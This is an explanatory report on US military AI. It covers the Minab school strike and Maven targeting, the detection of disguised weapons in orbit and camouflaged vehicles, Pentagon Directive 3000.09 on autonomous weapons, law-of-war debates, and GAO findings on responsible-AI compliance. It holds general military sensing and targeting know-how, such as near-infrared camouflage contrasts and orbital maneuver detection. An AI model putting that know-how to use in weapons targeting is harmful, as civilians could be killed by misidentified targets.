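One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives an early count of at least 175 deaths, and some later accounts put the number of children killed at 123. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) calls the strike the worst case of civilian harm from US operations in decades.

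Turse reported on 11 March that a US "targeting error" had led to the deaths. The explanation emerged later, mostly through Bloomberg's reporting. Shafirko (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary from June, gives the most detailed version. The United States had listed the site as a military facility. Several years before the war, when the site was already a school, an intelligence analyst studying possible targets noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to choose targets, so the information never reached commanders.

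Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), another Russian summary, reported in September that an internal Pentagon investigation blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI. O'Connor also lists ignored warnings among the reported causes.

Shafirko describes a different failure from an ignored warning. If the analyst's note sat in a separate tool, the people who approved the strike never had it, so they couldn't have ignored it. Either someone read and dismissed other warnings, or "ignored" is a loose word for a note that got lost. These would need different remedies, because dismissing a warning would be a failure of judgment and losing a note would be a failure of record keeping.

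### What did the AI do wrong?

"Over-reliance on AI" is just as vague. It could mean that Maven recommended the school as a target or moved it up the list, or that Maven only displayed an old record and the staff assumed any target in the system had already passed its checks. The press accounts don't establish which happened.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon investigation found AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, may not have malfunctioned, since it may have shown the site exactly as the database described it. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. But software that performs as programmed can still be badly designed, for instance if it displays a record that nobody has checked for ten years the same way as one from yesterday.

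The strike might also have happened without any AI. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience such casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He worries that AI could speed up this kind of error if it simply copies how militaries already work.

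Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is loose because, in the press accounts, the mistake was in a target record and nothing suggests that a weapon chose the school by itself.

The Pentagon could answer many of these questions, but it had not published its findings by 26 November. Lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The public still doesn't know what Maven displayed about the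 site, how old the latest image was or whether anyone who could have stopped the strike saw a warning. GAO's audit doesn't cover the strike, because its survey closed six months before the war began.

### A correct detection can be years out of date

If software correctly labels a building in a satellite image as a barracks, the label describes the building as it was when the satellite took the picture. If 2 percent of such sites change their use each year, about 180 labels on a list of 1,000 targets would be out of date after ten years, even if the software made no mistakes. If analysts had checked every site within the past year, at most about 20 would be out of date.

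This seems to be what went wrong at Minab. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the intelligence record did not reflect the change.

A newer image doesn't always solve the problem. From above, a school and a barracks can both look like a long building next to a yard. The signs of a school may be as small as a gap in a wall or some paint on the ground, and software trained to find vehicles has no label for them. Children would be outside only at certain hours, and at half a meter per pixel, each would be about one pixel wide.

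Other software compares two images of the same place and flags the differences, which would give an analyst a reason to look. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, an analyst had already noticed the change at Minab, and better detection would not have connected the two databases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found a similar obstacle in resupplying ammunition and planning air missions. Much of the data for these tasks is in slides and spreadsheets that belong to individual units, and getting access to it is harder than writing the software.

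One simple safeguard would be an expiry date, so that the program withholds any target whose use nobody has confirmed in, for example, the past 90 days. This would take time, since a force that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day would need 1,000 recent confirmations. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. To do so, they need to see possible reasons for doubt, such as the age of the information. They also need time, and Feldstein considers the time they now get to review each target "exceedingly small".

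### What could the counter-camouflage project be?

Almost nothing is public about this project beyond a picture caption in Eisner's NPR story, and it may be the same project as the Space Force's search for disguised weapons. The caption refers to "weapons for counter-camouflage", but "weapons" may be imprecise, since a sensor or software would fit the description better.

If it is instead a tool for finding hidden vehicles on the ground, it probably compares several kinds of image. Green paint can match leaves to the naked eye, but healthy leaves reflect about half of the near-infrared light that reaches them, and ordinary green paint reflects much less. In a near-infrared picture, a truck painted green looks dark among bright trees. Better military paints imitate leaves in near-infrared too, but a thermal camera may still detect the truck's hot engine. Software can search for spots that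 match their surroundings in one kind of image but not in another.

Training it would be difficult. Developers can photograph their own vehicles under their own camouflage nets, but the best-hidden enemy vehicles would look like ordinary forest in the training images, just as missed mines look like ordinary seabed.

### Following a dot in orbit

The Space Force wants AI to identify potential threats in orbit, including weapons disguised as debris. The Russian story doesn't mention which sensors the project uses or what kind of weapon it is meant to find, but the basic methods for tracking objects in space are well known.

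Most telescopes on the ground show an object in orbit only as a dot. Software has to recognize the object by how the dot moves and how its brightness changes, rather than by an outline, which it might use to recognize a tank.

Radar measures an object's distance and speed, but it works best for low orbits because its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometers up, where an echo is roughly 1.7 million times weaker than at 1,000 kilometers. Reflected sunlight weakens only about 1,300 times over the same range, so telescopes are better for high orbits. But telescopes usually need a clear, dark sky, and a single picture gives only the object's direction.

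Software calculates an object's orbit from several sightings and predicts where it should be next. Suppose a satellite fires its engine and gains 10 centimeters per second, much slower than walking pace. This slightly changes the time it takes to circle the Earth, and after a day the satellite is about 26 kilometers from where it would otherwise have been. Even a maneuver this small can be detected if the prediction was good.

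Predictions can also fail for harmless reasons. A solar storm, for example, makes the upper atmosphere denser, which slows objects in low orbits. Software can check for this by comparing nearby objects. If hundreds are off course in the same way, the atmosphere is probably the cause, but an object that is off course alone may have an engine.

Brightness gives another clue, because a tumbling broken panel flashes each time its flat side reflects the sun, perhaps every eight seconds, whereas a working satellite usually holds a steady position and changes brightness slowly. Brightness alone doesn't reveal size, because a small shiny object can look as bright as a large dark one.

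| What the sensors measure | What may suggest a working spacecraft | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit | A sudden change | A collision or leaking fuel can also move debris |
| Brightness | A slow, steady pattern | A weapon can tumble on purpose |
| Slowing by thin air | Less than expected for its size, so the object is heavy | Old engine parts are heavy too |
| Radio signals | Any transmission | A weapon can stay silent |

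Combining all this by hand would be a huge job, because sensors around the world see each object only briefly and someone has to work out which sightings belong together. If an object maneuvers between sightings, it seems to vanish and a new object seems to appear elsewhere. The Aerospace Corporation (2025) expects AI to have its greatest effect in this sort of work, where people have to analyze large amounts of complex data. Autonomy Global's *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens* describes a Space Force lab that is exploring tools to combine data from different sources. The lab would have machines do the repetitive work and project several possible outcomes, and would leave decisions about lethal force to people.

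### Why a disguised weapon is hard to find

Developers can train software to recognize trucks by collecting thousands of pictures of them, but nobody has thousands of confirmed examples of weapons disguised as debris. Developers therefore usually have the software learn how each known object normally behaves and flag any departure from that. With 30,000 objects to watch, even one false alarm per 1,000 objects each day would give analysts 30 false alarms a day.

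The more serious difficulty is that a well-disguised weapon behaves normally. If it drifts silently for five years, the software has nothing unusual to flag until it moves, and by then it may be close to its target. In 2014, for example, trackers took an object from a Russian launch, now known as Kosmos 2499, for debris until it began to maneuver. Its purpose is still unclear, since a satellite that practices approaching other objects could be meant for inspection, repair or attack.

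Some physical properties are harder to fake than behavior. In the thin upper air, a one-kilogram sheet of insulating foil with an area of one square meter slows down 100 times faster than a 100-kilogram spacecraft that presents the same area. An object that looks like foil but slows like a spacecraft is worth investigating. Analysts can also trace its orbit backward to see whether it came from a known breakup or from a satellite that had no reason to shed anything. Both checks can reduce the number of suspicious objects, but a heavy fragment of an old rocket could be mistaken for a weapon on the first check and perhaps on the second.

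The Space Force will also struggle to measure how well its software works. If an object that the software does not flag never attacks anything, it could be debris or a weapon that has not been used yet, so the Space Force cannot count how many weapons the software misses. The Space Force could test the software by having one of its own satellites imitate debris, but that would cover only disguises that its own engineers had thought of.

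## Must a person decide before these systems attack?

A person has to decide to use a weapon, but no Pentagon rule requires a person to approve every shot. A commander may switch on a weapon that then finds and attacks targets by itself if senior officials have approved the weapon or it belongs to an exempt type.

The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, and the latest published revision dates from January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. An official quoted by the Department of War called it "a clarification, not a major change".

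On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. It could have adopted one without announcing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any change, but the notice need not be public. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide to the rules, but it may have been replaced.

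Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June that rapidly updating the autonomous weapons policy could endanger US troops and allies. *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that among his worries was that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident so that the host country would restrict US bases. But Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that Trump's memorandum contained more continuity than change.

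### What "human judgment" means

The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself into a tank is semi-autonomous if a soldier picked the tank, however sophisticated its guidance. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it.

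Designers of all these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that the US government treats the term as flexible because the right level can differ between weapons and situations. A person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't have to control it manually.

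Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search 25 square kilometers of desert for half an hour and destroy any air-defense radar it finds. The commander has good intelligence that the enemy has radars there and that no civilians live nearby. Nobody approves the individual attacks, but the commander has judged the place, the time and the type of target in advance, so the mission could meet the standard. Sending the same drone over a busy port would require a much harder judgment.

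Official statements can obscure whether a person must approve each attack. A defense official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But before the directive was revised in 2023, CSIS, a Washington research institute, reported in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The revision didn't change that. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, which is true, but most people would take the statement to mean that a person approves each attack.

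### Senior review and its exceptions

An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon has passed realistic tests and whether it keeps to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't keep to those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for further instructions.

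Semi-autonomous weapons, certain defensive weapons, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects don't need this review. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need, although lawyers must still examine the weapon. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, so outsiders can't tell how many weapons have passed or failed.

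Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover some systems, including unarmed drones and cyber capabilities. If Cyber Command gave its AI agents tools to break into enemy networks, the directive wouldn't require anyone to approve the agents' targets, though the law of war and the command's own rules would still apply.

### Four cases

| Case | Status under the directive | Senior review | Closest known project |
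|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor alerts a vehicle's crew | Not a weapon by itself | No | The Army's XM30 sensors |
| A drone labels targets for an operator | Semi-autonomous if armed, outside the directive if not | No | The Navy's target recognition |
| A group of drones divides up targets | Semi-autonomous if a person selected the targets, autonomous if the drones did | Only if the drones select them | CHAOS |
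| A defensive system fires automatically | Operator-supervised autonomous | Usually not | None of the seven, though the XM30 will have such a system |

As far as anyone has reported, the XM30's sensors, the Space Force's search for disguised weapons and the software that searches satellite images only inform people. This could change without new hardware. If engineers connected the XM30's sensors to its gun and let it fire without the crew's approval, the vehicle would move from the first row of the table to the last.

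The Navy's project is harder to classify because RIA Novosti didn't report whether the craft carry weapons. If the project is AMMO, its drones hunt mines and are normally unarmed, so the directive wouldn't apply. On an armed boat, an operator would have to select targets from the software's labels. The definition sets no minimum time for selecting a target. An operator who approves 40 labeled boxes in a minute has arguably selected 40 targets, although approving them that quickly might not meet the broader test of appropriate judgment.

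Whether a group of drones is an autonomous weapon depends on who selects the targets. If an operator approves three missile launchers as targets and four drones decide among themselves which drone attacks which launcher, the operator has still selected every target. If the order is to destroy any launcher in a valley, the drones select the targets and the weapon is autonomous. Some cases are unclear because an operator may select a "specific target group", and a fourth launcher that turns up beside the approved three might or might not belong to it.

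The directive also limits what a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft may do when jamming cuts the link to its operator. The weapon may still attack targets an operator has already selected, but it must not pick new ones. SOCOM's public notice about CHAOS doesn't mention weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether this rule applies to the project.

Automatic defenses are the clearest example of legal weapons that fire without a person's approval. They are exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them, they attack objects and not people, and they protect a staffed base or a crewed vehicle from attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles. If a rocket is launched from 200 meters away and flies at 200 meters per second, the crew has one second to respond. Nobody could veto the first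 shot in that time, so supervision means being able to switch the system off after a mistake. The argument for automatic fire is weaker against a single drone 30 seconds away, because a person has time to decide, but it is strong again against 20 drones at once.

Hegseth is pushing for faster use of weapons against drones. In his memo of 5 November, he tells officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An official who hesitates over a doubtful weapon now has to explain why in writing. The memo still provides for legal reviews, and nothing in Vincent's account suggests that it permits automatic fire.

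### When software only recommends

The Marine Corps' agents and Maven are decision-support systems, which give people information or options. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so it largely does not apply to such software, even when the software's output leads to an attack.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes counting the software that assigns targets to drones as an autonomous weapon, arguing that it can itself select and engage targets. This is convincing when the software sends orders straight to a weapon. But the proposal would also cover any AI agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include one that forecasts the weather for a bombing raid. A better test would be whether a person has a real opportunity to reject the target before the weapon attacks.

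Congress is considering rules for both kinds of system. A House plan would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee went further in June, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its draft would write the directive's review into law and require manual fallbacks, records of how systems selected targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a human supervisor to approve each shot.

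The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon is asking to cut by two-thirds. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the draft would pass.

AI companies have tried to set their own limits through contracts. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". NSPM-11 now requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

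### What the law of war adds

The directive is policy, and the Pentagon can change or waive it. The law of war binds US forces whatever weapon they use. Under the rule of distinction, they may aim only at military objects, enemy fighters and civilians directly taking part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit the harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

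Recognition software can help with distinction, at least for objects such as tanks. Proportionality is much harder to automate. A drone might count four civilians beside a bridge-laying truck, but the value of destroying the truck depends on whether the enemy has another one and whether it needs to cross a river that night. A commander can weigh this before launching the drone, but the judgment is valid only while the facts stay the same. They may well do so for ten minutes over empty desert, but probably not for six hours over a city.

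Taking precautions is similarly difficult once a drone has lost its link. Nobody can call it back if a school bus drives up, so the limits set before launch have to prevent the harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether these duties require a human decision on each target, partly because they disagree about what counts as one attack. If a mission against ten vehicles is a single attack, the commander can make one judgment for all ten, but if each strike is a separate attack, someone arguably has to judge each one. The United States holds that the duties fall on people, not weapons, and that the law doesn't prescribe how people must carry them out.

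The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That approach works well when someone knowingly launches a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians, but less well when a properly tested drone hits an ambulance because of an error nobody foresaw. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so there may be nobody to convict. The state is still responsible for what its forces do and may owe compensation.

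Other weapons can leave that gap too. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States eventually paid the victims' families without accepting legal liability, and no court convicted anyone. Weapons that select their own targets could make such cases more common.

### The Red Cross and the United States

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, wants states to adopt new binding limits on autonomous weapons. Its 2021 proposal would ban those whose effects users can't adequately predict and all those that target people. It would restrict the rest to certain kinds of target, limit where and for how long they operate, keep them away from civilians, and require that a person be able to intervene.

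The ICRC's central argument is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon neither chooses nor knows the particular target or the exact moment of attack, because the weapon attacks when a sensor reading matches a stored profile. This is especially dangerous when the targets are people, because a surrendering soldier may look much like one who is still fighting, and the law protects only the one surrendering. The ICRC also considers it morally wrong to leave a decision to kill to software.

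Defenders of the US position can argue that the law already forbids weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target, so a ban on unpredictable ones would add little. They can also argue that a ban on targeting people would outlaw even a machine that made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. This objection is serious in principle, but nobody has publicly demonstrated such a machine, and the recognition software scored far lower on unfamiliar radar images than it did in ordinary tests.

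The United States does not support a ban. It argues, according to the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian harm. A country that requires its drones to stay linked to an operator could also lose to an enemy without that rule. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and most of them become useless if jamming cuts the link.

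CSIS says that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, but it also says in the same paper that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest.

The ICRC's supporters have a good answer on accuracy, because better aim mostly comes from software that helps a person hit a chosen target, and the proposed limits would not restrict that software. Their answer on jamming is weaker. A drone that loses contact can still fly on to a target that an operator has already selected, but the operator can't approve an attack on a launcher that the drone finds afterward.

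Verification is even harder, because a software update could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could see by looking at it. This seems a stronger reason to doubt a treaty than the claim about accuracy, but it is equally a reason to doubt the nonbinding promises that Washington prefers.

### What governments decided in Geneva

In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general called on governments to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments missed that deadline. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva. They agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*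 (Ziegler, 2026).

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text. Experts have two years to draft the rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and it is still undecided whether the rules will be binding.

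The parties decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a binding text again. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing much faster than diplomacy (Foulkes, 2026, *Killer robots*).

None of this restricts the ten US projects today. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered the Minab school strike, because the reported error was in a target record.

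### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Each armed service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

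A full combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The memo includes a plan to consult lawmakers by the end of December, but notes that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. Many of those could be drones flown by remote pilots, so "autonomous" in the command's name doesn't mean that its weapons will choose their own targets. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns human judgment or Directive 3000.09.

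The directive would still apply to the new command, but the officials who conduct senior reviews may soon have far more weapons to examine. The Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS.

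## Did the ten teams follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI?

The teams followed the guidelines only partly, according to what ten officials told GAO. Most teams had taken at least first steps toward following them. But four officials said the requirements for their projects didn't match the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. These answers are less damning than they sound, because some projects were at an early stage and the guidelines are not binding.

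### Principles, tenets and a plan

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five ethical principles for AI. People should remain accountable for what an AI system does ("responsible"), and developers should try to limit unintended bias ("equitable"). Staff should be able to find out how a system works and what data went into it ("traceable"). The system should have a defined purpose and pass tests for it ("reliable"), and people should be able to switch it off if it behaves in ways they didn't intend ("governable").

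Principles this broad are hard to apply. An engineer can't tell from the word "reliable" how many sea mines the Navy's software may miss. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice. The last column of this table gives invented examples of what each tenet could mean for drone sensors on an armored vehicle.

| Tenet | What it covers | Example |
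|---|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and clear responsibility, in each component and across the department | A named official answers for the sensor software |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback from users | Crews learn when the sensors tend to miss drones |
| Product and acquisition life cycle | Managing risk from design to retirement | Engineers reassess the risks after each software update |
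| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in a system's formal requirements | The contract limits false alarms per hour |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with companies, universities and allies | The Army shares its test methods with allies |
| AI workforce | Staff who know enough to build, buy and use AI | The program office can judge a supplier's test results |

The Pentagon followed with a plan in June 2022, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It divides the work into 64 "lines of effort", grouped by tenet and assigned to particular offices. Each component has to find the people and money for its own share. Officials told GAO that one of the first lines they finished was for each component to name or hire someone to lead its work on responsible AI.

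Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told Eisner that the tenets come from a memo and not from "a department instruction", which is a formal standing rule. She said the department had signaled that its people should follow them. A team that skips a tenet is ignoring its leaders' stated wishes but isn't breaking a regulation. It would be breaking one if it skipped a senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires.

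### What Hegseth changed in January 2026

Hegseth signed the new AI strategy and two related memos on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The six-page strategy (Department of War, 2026) is mostly about speed. Hegseth orders the CDAO to measure how quickly seven leading projects put AI into use, and to rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Suppliers' newest models should reach the troops within 30 days of public release.

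A month is a short time for retesting. If the Marine Corps has tested its agents on 500 tasks with one model, a newer model may do better overall but still fail some tasks the old one handled, and the Corps would have to test again to find out which.

Hegseth wants officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. He also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a law. The six tenets aren't in a law, so the board could presumably waive them too.

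The memo's list of blockers doesn't include "responsible AI", although Defense One counted it among them. In a separate section, Hegseth gives the term a different emphasis, banning models with "ideological 'tuning'" and requiring models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy sets out what an AI company forbids its customers to do with its products, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such terms. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to start putting "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

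The tenets mainly cover whether an AI system works and who is responsible for it, while Hegseth's section covers which uses a supplier may forbid and how objectively a model answers questions. A model with no usage restrictions can still mistake a fish trap for a mine. Hegseth didn't revoke the tenets, but he told the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with his memo, so the tenets may have changed since.

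Some of the older emphasis returned in June, when President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. The memorandum requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it. It defines robustness to include keeping up performance outside the intended operating conditions, where software did so badly in the experiments with radar images. Controllability includes the ability to monitor and correct a system. A team that cannot monitor its system would now be departing from the memorandum as well as from the 2021 tenets.

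### What the ten officials answered

The ten officials answered before either the strategy or Trump's memorandum existed. This table combines the results that Eisner and EconoTimes reported.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
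| Oversight bodies | Nine components had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven components had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

Bot Mutiny names all ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. If the Russian story describes the same report, the three projects it omits probably belong to the Air Force, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and one of the two intelligence agencies.

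None of these accounts links the answers in the table to particular projects. One official didn't know about monitoring, which would be a much more serious problem for satellite image software that analysts already use than for a vehicle that no soldier had yet driven.

### Risks, requirements and monitoring

Six officials had identified risks, as the guidelines ask. Any team working on drone sensors, for example, should have noticed that birds look like drones on radar. The answers from the four officials who had identified none are more worrying. Their systems' designs may not have been settled, which would make operational risks hard to list, or they may not have looked for any. It would have been more useful to ask what each team did about the risks it found, but neither news account reports an answer.

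The answer about requirements is also ambiguous. In Eisner's account, four officials said their requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that the requirements conflict with the tenets. EconoTimes writes that they said no requirements matched the tenets, which suggests only that nobody had written any with the tenets in mind.

The second seems more likely. A requirement is a formal statement of what a system has to do, such as "detect a small drone at 900 meters", and an early project may have few of them. A team could also have strict limits on false alarms as part of ordinary engineering, without calling them responsible AI. But if the requirements really don't cover errors or human control, the gap is serious, because contractors and testers work from the requirements. Adding a limit on false alarms after the contractor has delivered the sensor would probably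 cost more and might not be possible.

"Don't know" is a reasonable answer about monitoring if a system is years from use, like the XM30, but monitoring takes preparation. Suppose 90 percent of a detector's alerts were correct in testing, but only 80 percent are correct in the field. An analyst who checks 20 alerts would expect to find 16 correct. But a detector that was still as good as in testing would get 16 or fewer right about 13 percent of the time by chance, so 20 checks would be weak evidence of a decline. With 200 checks, the analyst would expect 160 correct instead of 180, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

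Someone therefore has to save hundreds of alerts, along with the images behind them, and find out what was really there. A vehicle needs storage and a way to send the data back, and someone must be assigned to check it. A team that decides on monitoring only after deployment may find that its system never kept the data. The seven officials who expected monitoring may have had such a plan, or they may only have assumed that another office would handle it.

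Officials also told GAO about obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified systems, where much military AI has to run. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms. This lack of transparency is a direct problem for the principle of traceability, and a team can't solve it alone. It could become more common if the Pentagon buys new commercial models within a month of their release.

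Nine components had set up oversight bodies or begun to, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. So at least two had started creating a body without taking steps to set up its activities.

### What can ten cases show about 378?

If GAO had drawn the ten projects at random from the 378 reported ones, and four of the ten lacked requirements that match the tenets, standard statistical methods would put the share among all projects anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, or roughly 45 to 280 projects. That range is too wide to be of much use as an estimate.

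The real sample is weaker than that because GAO examined one project per component, so a component with a hundred projects counts as much as one with five. Outsiders can't examine the other projects themselves, either. Unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon doesn't have to publish a list of its AI use cases, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and the list GAO's auditors used for that review was classified.

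But ten cases are enough to disprove a general claim. For example, the four projects without requirements based on the tenets would disprove a claim that every Pentagon AI project has them. The results about oversight bodies may also apply more broadly than the others, since a component's oversight body presumably deals with more than one project, and the ten components include all five armed services in the department.

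However, the survey closed 14 months before GAO published its report, and some projects may have gained requirements or a monitoring plan since then. Officials were also describing their own work, so they had some reason to make their projects look orderly. If that affected their answers, the projects probably followed the guidelines less closely than the survey suggests.

### Three people for the whole department

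Officials told GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to provide this help, had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The ten posts date from a 2023 memo and include an AI ethicist. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

With three people for 378 reported projects, there are 126 projects per person. If all ten posts were filled, there would be about 38. The staff don't have to review every project, since the components do most of the work, but they are responsible for tools and guidance that every component is supposed to use.

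The division's working council, where components compare problems and solutions, stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't meet again until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what other components did.

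GAO's survey ran from June to August 2025, mostly or entirely within that gap. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring had gone at least half a year without the obvious place to ask about it.

The 2022 plan is also behind schedule. By April 2026, the Pentagon had finished 35 of its 64 lines of effort, or about 55 percent. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from the news blog Bureaucracy Times, compared this with the department's targets of 56 percent by fiscal 2024, 76 percent by 2025 and 84 percent by 2026. In April 2026, the Pentagon was therefore one line short of its target for September 2024. To reach the 2026 target, it would have had to finish 19 more lines in about five months, after taking almost four years to finish the first 35.

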